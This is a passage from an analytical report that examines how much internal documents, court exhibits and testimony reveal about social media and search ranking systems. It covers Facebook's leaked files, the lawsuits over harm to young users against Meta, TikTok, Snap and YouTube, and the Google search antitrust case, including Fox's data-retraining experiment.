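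The evidence from political parties is weaker still. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team said it had gone from 50% negative posts to 80% because of the 2018 algorithm change. These figures are the team's estimates, and a party has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for its attacks on opponents. But the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India, which makes the Polish team's claim harder to dismiss.

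### How far to trust the documents

Facebook soon changed the 2018 settings in some countries. It found in April 2018 that relying on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits. The table of points is therefore weak evidence of what someone in India saw in 2019.

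Some of the documents describe plans that Facebook never carried out. In 2019 employees proposed cutting the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero, and a later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at a value of four. At the last minute, Facebook abandoned the plan to apply such measures worldwide. Someone who saw only the proposal could easily have mistaken it for the formula in use.

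Haugen worked on the Civic Integrity team, which looked for political harm on the platform, so the files she chose probably contain more criticism than a random sample of the company's documents would. Many are conversations among staff, as New America's *Meta's Missteps* notes, and the redactions often make it hard to tell whether the writer was in charge of a system or just had an opinion about it. In a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", one employee argued that ranking had made friendship on Facebook less meaningful by removing the downside of adding people one doesn't care about. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The same employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", which a news story could easily leave out.

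In 2021, Facebook disputed the importance of the documents more than their authenticity. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the feed already considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but the internal researchers had made a narrower claim. An experiment that outside academics ran with Meta in 2020, which solomonmg discusses in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, does complicate the idea that Facebook's ranking traps people among those who agree with them.

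The company had a better case when it objected that its research on teenagers had been quoted selectively. One SEC complaint quotes an internal statement that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, more girls who struggled with the issue said the app made it better than said it made it worse. Both claims can be true, since 30% of a group might say an app makes things worse, which is alarming, while 40% say it makes things better, which supports the company. Neither claim measures the app's actual effect, because both rely on what girls believed that effect was.

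Meta was still making this complaint five years later. In August 2026 a senior data analyst at Meta testified to a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research. He said a famous leak, presumably Haugen's, had shown him that such work could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The 64% figure supports his concern, but the usual way to correct a misleading extract is to provide the full study with its methods, and Meta has that study. The state's lawsuit ended in a settlement later that month, as Hall (2026) reports in *Internal Meta documents were at the center*.

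### Later insiders and their legal protection

Former employees have since testified in person. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified in a California trial that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). A former executive in charge of "responsible innovation" told the Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg had brushed aside her concerns about filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, but that employees generally meant well on safety (Law360, *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*).

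Haugen's main legal protection came from the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which forbids companies to retaliate against people who report wrongdoing to the SEC. The Act also lets the SEC pay people whose original information leads to successful enforcement, and by 2020 such awards had reached $500 million. Haugen's lawyer said the Act protected her from lawsuits, but published accounts of her case mention no court ruling confirming this.

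The protection covers only reports about breaches of securities law, so Haugen's lawyers had to present harm to teenagers as a matter of what Facebook had told its shareholders. They did the same in February 2022 in two further complaints, about misinformation on climate change and covid-19, according to The Washington Post's *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Misled Investors About Climate*. An engineer who finds that a ranking change is hurting users, at a company that has told investors nothing false about it, has a much weaker claim. Someone who works at a privately owned platform, or who goes to a newspaper without going to the SEC, may too. The SEC can also decline to investigate, and it would not tell CBS whether it was investigating Haugen's complaints.

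## Internal documents and testimony in the lawsuits over young users

Haugen could take only the files she had access to, and she decided which of them mattered. Discovery in a lawsuit can also reveal data and private messages that few employees ever see. Thousands of American families, school districts and governments have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube's owner, Google, over harm to young users. By October 2025 the lawsuits had produced millions of pages of internal documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Massive Legal Siege’ Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025). The public has seen only a fraction of this material, and little of that concerns ranking.

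### Two groups of cases

The federal lawsuits went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, and those in California state courts went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. Each judge oversees discovery and decides the legal questions shared by the cases in her group, so a company has to produce a given email only once per group. The claims remain separate lawsuits, so one plaintiff's win does not decide the other cases. The judge and the parties choose a few test cases, known as bellwethers, for early trial to see how juries react.

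Published counts of the cases differ widely. *Fact Sheet Landmark 2026 Social Media Cases* (2026), from Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, lists more than 1,600 plaintiffs in Los Angeles and more than 235 in Oakland. A few months later, Ortutay (2026), of the Associated Press, reported 1,200 cases like one brought by a Kentucky school district. Some of the gap may come from comparing plaintiffs with lawsuits.

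Plaintiffs in both courts rely on much the same legal theory. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says in its summary of the federal cases that the plaintiffs allege the platforms are defective because the companies designed them to maximise screen time, which can encourage addictive behaviour in adolescents.

This theory is partly a way around Section 230, which stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's posts. Suppose a 13-year-old becomes ill after seeing posts that praise fasting. If her parents sue the platform for showing her those posts, it can answer that other users wrote them. But if they sue because the app sent her notifications at 2 a.m. and started a new video whenever one ended, they are complaining about features the company built, regardless of what the videos showed.

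The lawyers in the first Los Angeles trial took the second approach, arguing that infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters made the apps a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* quotes the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks explaining the theory: "It's your own conduct, not somebody else's." AEI's *Federal Multidistrict Litigation and Social Media Addiction* recounts that Gonzalez Rogers issued five rulings between November 2023 and February 2025 that narrowed the federal claims without dismissing them all.

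The theory applies less clearly to ranking than to infinite scroll. A feed can scroll forever whatever it contains, but a ranking system chooses among posts, much as a publisher does. The companies have also argued that they are making editorial decisions protected by the First Amendment. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore had good reason to concentrate on notifications, time limits and age checks, which is probably one reason the public exhibits contain so little about ranking.

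### The school districts' brief

An unredacted brief that school districts had filed in the federal litigation became public in November 2025. It runs to more than 200 pages and covers all four companies, but its most detailed allegations are against Meta. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) takes its headline from the brief's allegation that Meta shut down a 2020 study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week.

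The brief is a lawyer's argument, and many of the documents it quotes were still under seal. Partly unsealed exhibits entered the court record on 20 January 2026, allowing readers to compare some of the quotations with fuller extracts for the first time. Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026) lists several dozen of these exhibits.

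The best-known line in the brief reads differently in the exhibit. RNZ (2025), carrying a CNN report, quoted Meta researchers as writing "IG (Instagram) is a drug … we're basically pushers". In Tech Oversight Project's transcription of the exhibit, the first message is "Oh my gosh yall IG is a drug" and the second is "Lol, I mean , all social media. We're basically pushers". The missing words extend the drug comparison to all social media, and the "lol" makes it harder to tell how seriously the writer meant it. The second message also looks like a colleague's reply, although The Markup attributes both lines to one researcher.

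The exchange is still embarrassing for Meta. According to The Markup, the researcher then blamed directives from above for "making sure people keep coming back for more". That is an employee's opinion of the company's priorities in September 2020, and it doesn't explain how Instagram chose posts.

The school districts also say Meta's researchers found "mild" problematic use among 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems among 3.1%, but that the company published only an estimate of 3.1%, which it described as an upper bound. Previn Warren, one of the lead lawyers, called this "a lie". Whether he is right depends on how the published study defined problematic use, since 3.1% could be correct if the definition covered only severe cases. Neither percentage shows how much of the problematic use ranking caused.

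### What the documents show about ranking

Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, calls its list "smoking-gun evidence". Such groups naturally pick the worst documents, but this list often quotes them directly, which makes it more useful than a summary. The table below sorts some of this material by subject. The TikTok entries come from a complaint by the state of Kentucky.

| | Ranking | Other design choices | Age checks and marketing |
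|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A 2018 plan to demote memes and boost teenagers' posts in the News Feed | A 2019 study: "Teens can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to" | 2018 slides valuing a 13-year-old user at "roughly $270" over a lifetime |
| YouTube | A draft naming "low quality content recommendations" as a problem for teenagers | 2018 slides: autoplay "could be potentially disrupting sleep patterns" | A 2020 business case for "Onboarding kids into Google's Ecosystem" |
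| TikTok | A test in which an employee reached a "negative" filter bubble in 20 minutes | A time prompt that cut teenagers' use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day | An instruction to leave reported accounts alone unless they identified the user as under 13 |
| Snap | Nothing in the list | 2023 slides on design changes to address "negative perceptions" about young users | 2017 research finding that 64% of users aged 13 to 21 used Snapchat at school |

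YouTube's undated draft describes the two biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing on the site. One was "low quality content recommendations that can convey & normalize unhealthy beliefs or behaviors", and the other was prolonged, unintentional use that displaced sleep or time with friends. This is good evidence that staff thought the recommendations were a problem. The quoted passage does not identify the signals that promoted such videos or give the number of teenagers who saw them, and a draft may not represent the company's settled view.

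YouTube may have had little data to settle the matter. In a 2021 presentation about autoplay and digital wellbeing, someone asked how the company was measuring wellbeing, and the answer was "we're not?" The question mark leaves some doubt, but another document in the list contains a similar admission that staff did not know whether break and bedtime reminders worked.

Meta's 2018 plan is weaker evidence, because Tech Oversight Project paraphrases it. By its account, a youth team listed three "levers" for gaining teenage users: getting people to complete their school profiles, demoting memes and boosting posts by teenagers. The last two are ranking changes, which suggests that staff wanted to adjust the feed to recruit teenagers. The document does not show that Facebook made either change, and Haugen's files contain several ranking proposals that the company dropped.

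Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury in 2026 that the company wants to increase teenagers' "sessions" rather than their total time in the app, though he admitted that the time had been rising too, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. If a session is one visit to the app, a teenager who spends an hour a day on Instagram in twelve five-minute visits counts for twelve sessions, while one who spends the hour in a single visit counts for one. A company with this goal would want frequent returns more than long visits. That differs slightly from the plaintiffs' claim about screen time, but frequent visits are not obviously better than long ones for a teenager trying to do homework.

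Knowing a company's goal also doesn't reveal the weights its algorithm uses to rank posts. The published summary of his evidence doesn't give the amount, if any, by which a predicted return visit raises a post's score. Jurors may have heard more, because the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm was the first defence witness in the same trial. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*, the public summary of that testimony, is about the executive's argument that protecting children also protects the company's profits.

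The lack of information about Snap's ranking is hard to interpret. Snapchat opens to a camera, as the company told the coroner in Molly Russell's case, so ranking may matter less there. But the lawyers may have asked about other things, or the relevant exhibits may still be sealed.

There is much more evidence about age checks and marketing. According to one Meta document shown to the Los Angeles jury, the way to "win big with teens" was to recruit them as "tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13. Both documents are good evidence that Meta knew it had underage users. Slides in the federal case cited an internal YouTube discussion in which accounts that broke YouTube's rules on minors lasted an average of "938 days before detection". That average can include only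 accounts that YouTube eventually found. A spokesman called the slide "a cherry-picked view of a much larger safety framework".

### Kentucky's failed redaction

On 8 October 2024 a group of states sued TikTok, after 14 attorneys general had investigated the company for more than two years. The attorneys general had agreed to keep its internal material confidential, so they blacked out parts of their complaints. Kentucky Public Radio found that it could read the blacked-out text in Kentucky's complaint by copying it and pasting it elsewhere, which exposed about 30 pages. A state judge sealed the whole complaint at Kentucky's request, but NPR, the American public radio network, had already reviewed the hidden passages for *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024).

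Most of those passages summarise TikTok's studies and messages rather than reproducing them, so news coverage often gives a journalist's account of a state lawyer's account of a TikTok document. The most widely repeated claim, that users are likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes, reached readers this way.

| Step | Statement | Source of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People form a habit after 260 videos | TikTok, as the journalists report it |
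| 2 | After 260 videos, a user "is likely to become addicted to the platform" | Kentucky |
| 3 | Videos "can be as short as 8 seconds" and play automatically | Kentucky |
| 4 | 260 × 8 seconds = 2,080 seconds, or 34 minutes 40 seconds | Arithmetic implied by Kentucky's figure |
| 5 | An average user is likely to become addicted "in under 35 minutes" | Kentucky |

Only the first step comes from TikTok, and the published accounts don't explain how the company measured a habit. It may have found that new users who watched 260 videos usually came back the following week. That pattern would be useful to a company trying to keep its users, but it wouldn't prove that the 260th video, or all 260 together, caused anyone to return, because people who already like an app watch more of it.

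The second step replaces "habit" with "addiction". Checking the weather every morning is a habit, but addiction usually implies a loss of control and some harm, and Kentucky's allegation would need separate evidence of both. TikTok had research linking "compulsive usage" with poorer memory, more anxiety and other problems, but that was a correlation, and the published extracts don't connect it to the figure of 260.

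The third and fourth steps treat a very short video as typical. At 15 seconds each, 260 videos take 65 minutes, and at 30 seconds, over two hours. The actual time could also be shorter than Kentucky calculated, since many people swipe past a video before it ends. Kentucky's calculation gives no average viewing time, which TikTok would certainly have. It also suggests that users watched the videos in a single sitting, although they might have watched TikTok's 260 videos over a week.

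Other figures from the same documents make it hard to believe that addiction is likely after 260 videos. Teenagers spent around 108.5 minutes a day on TikTok. At 25 seconds a video, that is 260 videos, so the average teenager would reach Kentucky's threshold in about a day. TikTok also estimated that 95% of smartphone users under 17 opened the app at least once a month. If Kentucky's threshold were right, most American teenagers with phones would probably have become addicted soon after installing the app. It is much more plausible that TikTok meant something milder by "a habit".

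Kentucky's claim about how quickly TikTok users can become addicted lost some of its attribution as it spread. The first NPR story credited it to the state's attorney general in the heading. Two days later, *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) used the heading "You can be “addicted” in under 35 minutes, or 260 videos", although the text beneath still credited the investigators. The figure of 260 videos reportedly comes from a company document, while the 35 minutes is an allegation.

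### "Not attractive subjects"

Kentucky also alleged that TikTok had changed its algorithm to show fewer people it considered unattractive. If true, this is a more important disclosure than the 260 videos, because it identifies a factor in the ranking. The evidence again consists of several statements, some stronger than others.

An internal TikTok report on the main feed noted "a high volume of … not attractive subjects", which shows that someone at the company was assessing how people in the videos looked. Kentucky's lawyers, in their own words rather than TikTok's, wrote that the company acted on the report by "changing the TikTok algorithm to show fewer" such people. They added that TikTok "took active steps to promote a narrow beauty norm" that could harm young users.

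The two NPR stories cite different sources for the change. The first says Kentucky's investigators found that TikTok had retooled the algorithm, while the second says "TikTok's documents showed" the change. The investigators may well have seen a launch announcement or an experiment report, but neither story quotes one, so outsiders can't rule out that the change was only proposed, or was tested on a small share of users.

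The stories also describe the change differently. One says that TikTok amplified people it viewed as beautiful, and the other adds that it reduced the visibility of people it did not. In a weighted ranking formula, these could be separate settings, a bonus for some videos and a penalty for others. The published material does not state whether human reviewers or a model judged attractiveness, how many points the judgment was worth, which countries it applied to or when it ended. It also includes no measurement of the effect on young users, and Kentucky wrote only that the change "could" harm them.

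### Twenty minutes to a filter bubble

The strongest published evidence about TikTok's ranking comes from employees who tested it and recorded what they saw. TikTok defined a "filter bubble" as what happens when personalised algorithms show someone only information that fits their existing beliefs. In internal experiments, staff used test accounts to see how quickly they would enter a negative filter bubble. An employee who followed several accounts in the "painhub" and "sadnotes" categories wrote that "it took me 20 mins to drop into ‘negative’ filter bubble", and that the videos had lowered their mood. Another employee noticed "a lot of videos mentioning suicide".

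Allyn and colleagues quote these statements directly, so the statements depend much less on Kentucky's interpretation. Like Facebook's test accounts, they show what the system offered to a user with particular interests. But the employee had chosen to follow sad accounts, and the quotation does not show which posts came from those accounts and which TikTok added. A better experiment would have compared several accounts, including some that followed nothing sad, and counted the recommended videos in each.

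According to a more general figure in another document, half an hour on the app without a break was enough to put users into filter bubbles, which may include harmless ones about baking or football. There is clearer evidence of what TikTok knew in a 2020 safety presentation, where employees warned that the app "can serve potentially harmful content expeditiously".

The complaint also describes moderation, which affects the feed by removing videos or making them ineligible for recommendation. TikTok's policies allowed some videos about disordered eating and dangerous driving to stay on the site but kept them out of the For You feed or gave them lower priority. TikTok's "leakage" rates, the share of rule-breaking material it failed to remove, were 35.71% in one category, 39.13% in another and 100% in a third. These rates could come from very small samples, since 5 out of 14 is 35.71% and 9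 out of 23 is 39.13%.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". That seems fair for the 35-minute figure, where Kentucky added most of the reasoning itself. It is less convincing for the 20-minute test, because the sentence describing it would be hard to read as reassuring in any context. Haurek also said TikTok had voluntarily introduced default time limits. In TikTok's own test, its 60-minute prompt cut teenagers' use by about a minute and a half a day, or 1.4%, and the company measured the tool's success by "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

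### Two jury verdicts

Juries decided two cases against these companies in March 2026. On 24 March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection laws by misleading people about the safety of its platforms. The jurors found thousands of violations, each of which counted separately towards the penalty, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. The state's case was largely about sexual predators on Facebook and Instagram. The jury could find that Meta had misled the public about safety without deciding how its feeds rank posts.

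A judge heard the second phase without the jury. On 6 August he found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta has said it will appeal.

The Los Angeles jury heard the case of Kaley G.M., who was 20 at the time. She testified that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and would run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Meta and Google pointed to medical records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

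According to Michigan Public, the jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use of social media was a "substantial factor" in her struggles and whether the platforms' defective design had directly caused her distress. They did not have to decide whether the companies had created her illness. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. This standard is close to the "more than minimal" contribution that the coroner found in Molly Russell's case.

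On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. Ten jurors agreed and two disagreed on the questions about negligent design, foreseeability and harm, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). The vote on damages and the division of fault was nine to three, the narrowest majority that California accepts in a civil case. These are the sums:

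| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 70% | 30% |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million |

The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities, so this finding carries more weight than a verdict of negligence alone. But the published accounts of the verdict don't separate the effect of recommendations from that of autoplay, notifications or beauty filters, and a juror could have voted for Kaley while believing that Instagram's ranking had not harmed her.

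Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said the case misunderstood YouTube, which it called a streaming platform rather than a social media site. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June. The Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July. Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that YouTube did too, though the station labels the article AI-assisted.

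### Settlements before a verdict

Since then, the companies have settled several major cases before a jury decided them. The first federal test case, brought by the Breathitt County School District in rural Kentucky, ended in May 2026, weeks before trial. Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to pay $27 million in total and that the next test case would come from a school district in Tucson, Arizona.

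Tennessee's lawsuit against Meta came closer to a verdict, settling near the end of a month-long trial in Nashville. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reported that the state's attorney general told jurors on 27 July that Meta's researchers had revealed harm to teenagers but that the public "warning never came". The jurors heard the witnesses testify about Instagram's algorithm and its goals for teenagers, but because of the settlement they did not decide whether Meta had concealed anything. The testimony survives because CVN, which films trials, recorded the full proceeding, according to its *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026).

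The same settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland that had begun on 18 August. At the trial, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of breaking their consumer protection laws. A group of 29 states alleged that Meta had collected personal data from children it knew were under 13 without their parents' consent, and had used the data to train AI models. Meta argued that it couldn't have misled anyone about addiction because "social media addiction" is not a recognised psychiatric condition.

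Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying late on 25 August and defended the company's record on child safety. The settlement came the next morning, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Zuckerberg had already testified in Los Angeles, where he told the jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. The plaintiffs would answer that people often keep using things that are bad for them.

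The settlement covers 47 states. Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), and could pay up to the widely reported $17 billion, depending on whether companies such as TikTok, Snap and YouTube accept similar terms. Reuters gives a maximum of $16.68 billion, apparently because it counts $459.3 million for older privacy claims separately. Meta denied wrongdoing, so the settlement does not establish that the states were right. Before the trial, Meta had said the four states were seeking up to $1.4 trillion, while the states suggested a figure closer to $200 billion. Either amount would give a company a strong reason to settle, even if it expected to win.

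Most of the settlement's terms concern features other than ranking. Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block, and hide like counts from them. It must also offer them a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and can report concerns to the states, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. The auditor could in principle examine how Instagram ranks posts for teenagers today, which cannot be learned from either jury verdict.

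Friedman (2026), in *Tennessee to receive $750M of $17B Facebook, Instagram settlement*, reported that Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same framework "right away". Meta would have to pay up to $4.9 billion more if its rivals agreed, but teenagers who reached their limit on Instagram would have fewer other platforms to switch to. The judge has approved the deal, according to Baker Donelson's *$17 Billion and Counting*. Texas, New Mexico and Florida are not part of it, and Florida is still suing Meta.

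Families' claims continued after the settlement with the states. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media*. The plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old, as *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported. Meta settled with K.D.B. two days later. Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, before the lawyers had finished choosing a jury.

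## Sworn testimony and a retraining experiment in the Google search case

The American antitrust case against Google produced far more detail about ranking than the lawsuits over young users, because the government needed that detail to prove its claim. At the trial in autumn 2023, Google engineers explained under oath how Google orders its search results. Two computer scientists, one for each side, then disagreed about how much the quality of those results depends on recording what users click.

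### Why the case turned on clicks

Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 under its default-search contracts with companies such as Apple and Mozilla. The trial was mainly about these contracts, unlike the EU's Google Shopping case, which was about how Google ranked competing shopping sites. The government argued that, besides bringing in advertising revenue, the contracts gave Google a vast record of what people search for and click on, and kept similar records out of competitors' reach.

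Judge Amit Mehta described the resulting loop in his ruling, *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024). More user data improves the results, which attracts more users and advertisers, and the extra revenue pays for more default contracts, which bring in more data. The argument fails if click data does little to improve results, because the contracts then would not have deprived Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of anything important.

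Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its American rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Michael Whinston, an economist, analysed 3.7 million different phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing. They had typed 93% of these only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing. Rare phrases matter because a search engine has no earlier clicks to learn from when it receives a query for the first time.

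### What the ranking system counts

Navboost, the component that uses clicks most directly, stores which pages users clicked after entering a given query. Mehta found that Google trained it on 18 months of user data until 2017 and has used 13 months since then. He also found that those 13 months of data are equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's. A slide in Oard (2023), *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, which the government's computer scientist used at trial, gives the equivalent as over 13 years. On these estimates, Google was collecting about 12 to 16 times as much user data as Bing.

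Some of the clearest descriptions of the system come from notes of two phone calls in early 2025, when Google engineers briefed an expert who was working with the company's lawyers. The notes became exhibits in the second, remedies phase of the case. The engineers were not under oath, and someone else wrote down what they said. Pandu Nayak, a vice-president of search, took part in the first call. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Navboost is a table of how often users click on a particular page for a particular query, divided by location and device type.

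Glue does a similar job for the whole results page, which mixes ordinary web links with "search features" such as images, maps and sports scores. People often look at a picture without clicking on it, so Glue also counts hovering, scrolling and swiping. Google uses the combined measure to decide whether to show a feature and where to put it. A faster version, Instant Glue, uses only the last 24 hours of activity, with a delay of about ten minutes. One example in an internal document is a search for "nice pictures" on the day of the attack in Nice, France. Instant Glue would suppress the usual block of images, because most people searching for those words that day wanted news and pictures from the city.

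Hyung-Jin Kim, who spent many years developing Navboost, took part in the second call. The notes, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), list three fundamental signals that Google combines to judge whether a page is relevant to a query:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Anchors | Links from other pages to this one |
| Body | The terms that appear in the page |
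| Clicks | Historically, how long a user stayed on the page before returning to the results |

Google also gives each page a quality score, Q*, meant to capture how trustworthy the page is. The score depends mostly on the site rather than the query, so it usually stays the same from one search to the next. Kim started the page-quality team about 17 years before the call, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of pages on each topic.

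The notes of Nayak's call also explain roughly how Google puts its signals together. It uses over 100 raw signals, and combines them into a smaller number of top-level signals using their logarithms:

top-level signal = sum of (weight × log of raw signal)

With a logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount. If a raw signal were a count of clicks, going from 100 clicks to 200 would raise the score as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, which would help stop very popular pages from dominating. The public copy of the notes does not include the weights.

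Google's engineers had good reasons not to rank pages by clicks alone. One early signal compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google showed it. The first link on a page gets more clicks partly because it comes first, so the signal tended to keep it there. An engineer had to develop a version that corrected for position. Clickbait is another problem. Nayak testified, in the court's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), that when Google made small improvements to page quality, its experiments on live users tended to come out worse. If Google moves clickbait down the page, people who still want it have to look for it, which counts as a loss in the experiment.

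Nayak also demonstrated an internal debugging tool during the 2025 call. He typed in a query, and the tool showed each of the ten web links with its score on every top-level signal and its total score. The tool can also compare any two results to show why one scored higher. Kim said that engineers had built almost every signal by hand so that they could find and fix problems. In other investigations, a company that says its ranking is too complicated to explain may have a similar tool for its own staff.

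### What Google had said about clicks

Google's staff had been more dismissive in public. In a 2019 question-and-answer session on Reddit, the Google search analyst Gary Illyes said theories about click-through rates and "dwell time", how long someone stays on a page, were generally made up, though he acknowledged that one component, RankBrain, used old data about what people did on the results page. But Kim's description of the click signal is close to a definition of dwell time. Because the notes use the word "historically", it is unclear whether Google still measured clicks that way in 2019.

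Internal documents described the value of user data much more enthusiastically. Mehta quoted one that said if users react well to a page, "we figure it is good", and that this, "grossly simplified", was the source of Google's magic. But in its *Key takeaways from the Search trial*, Google said that experts and its top engineers had testified that the Justice Department "overstates the value of click-and-query data".

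That statement does not deny that Google uses clicks, and Google conceded in court that data on user behaviour has "some utility for search quality". The dispute was over how useful the data is. Newer components need much less of it, using only a billion training examples where some older signals use up to a trillion. Google's lawyers therefore asked Edward Fox, a computer scientist, to measure how much worse Google's search engine would be if it had as little data as Bing.

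### Retraining six components

Fox's 2022 experiment with Google mainly varied the amount of training data. Google made a frozen copy of its search engine, then retrained six ranking components, including Navboost and RankBrain, using about as much user data as Bing was estimated to have. Oard recalled that this was about one-twentieth of the original amount. Google ran a sample of queries through both versions, and human raters scored the results.

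The raters came from a pool of about 16,000 people around the world, who work from a public 160-page manual. Google combines their judgments of the top five results into a score from 0 to 100. Nayak admitted that it was tricky to explain what one point means, but said that the score would fall by roughly half a point if Google removed Wikipedia from its index.

Fox compared the loss from retraining with the gap that Google had measured between itself and Bing:

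| | Loss from less data | Gap between Google and Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured difference, in points | 0.113 | 3.924 |
| Margin of error | ± 0.117 | ± 0.328 |
| Range | −0.004 to 0.230 | 3.596 to 4.252 |
| Multiple of the Wikipedia loss | 0.2 | 7.8 |

Fox concluded that differences in user data explained only 2.9% of Bing's disadvantage (0.113 divided by 3.924). When a lawyer asked what explained the other 97%, he said he didn't know, but that "it's not from user interaction data".

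The margin of error on the loss is slightly larger than the loss, so the result is compatible with the missing data having made no difference, or with a loss twice as large. But even the largest loss in that range is only 6.4% of the smallest gap in the gap's own range. Random sampling error therefore could not make Fox's result support the government. To challenge it, Oard had to argue that the experiment measured the wrong things.

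An average can also hide a large loss on a few queries. If the whole loss of 0.113 points came from 5% of queries, those queries would have lost an average of 2.26 points, more than four times the Wikipedia loss. Oard testified that the effect on rare queries was substantial and statistically significant. The numbers are blacked out in his public slides, so outsiders cannot check how large the effect was.

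### Oard's objections

Oard's most specific complaint was that Google had left too much of the search engine unchanged. He testified that Fox had chosen the six components for their effect on the ranking of ordinary web links, according to the court transcript, *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC* (2023). Fox estimated that they accounted for about 82% of the effect of user data on that ranking, and Oard thought the figure might be anywhere from 70% to 85%. But Google also uses such data to correct spelling, choose images and decide which pages to keep in its index. Glue was not one of the six, although Fox said that retraining Navboost might have had some effect on it.

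The raters' score covered the whole page, including features that Google had not retrained, so it would only partly reflect a decline in the web links. Google gives the five positions weights of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. Suppose images, a map and a video take the first three positions, and web links take the last two. The links would then carry 0.45 of a total weight of 2.28, or about 20%. If losing data made both links 10 points worse, a weighted average for the page would fall by only about 2 points. Google had another version of the score that counted only web links, and Oard said it would have given a cleaner comparison.

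Oard also argued that Google's ratings probably exaggerated its lead over Bing. All six components learn partly from the raters' scores, so Google trains its system for the test it then uses to compare itself with Bing. He compared this to an American and a British driving school, whose pupils would do better on their own country's test even if they were all equally good drivers.

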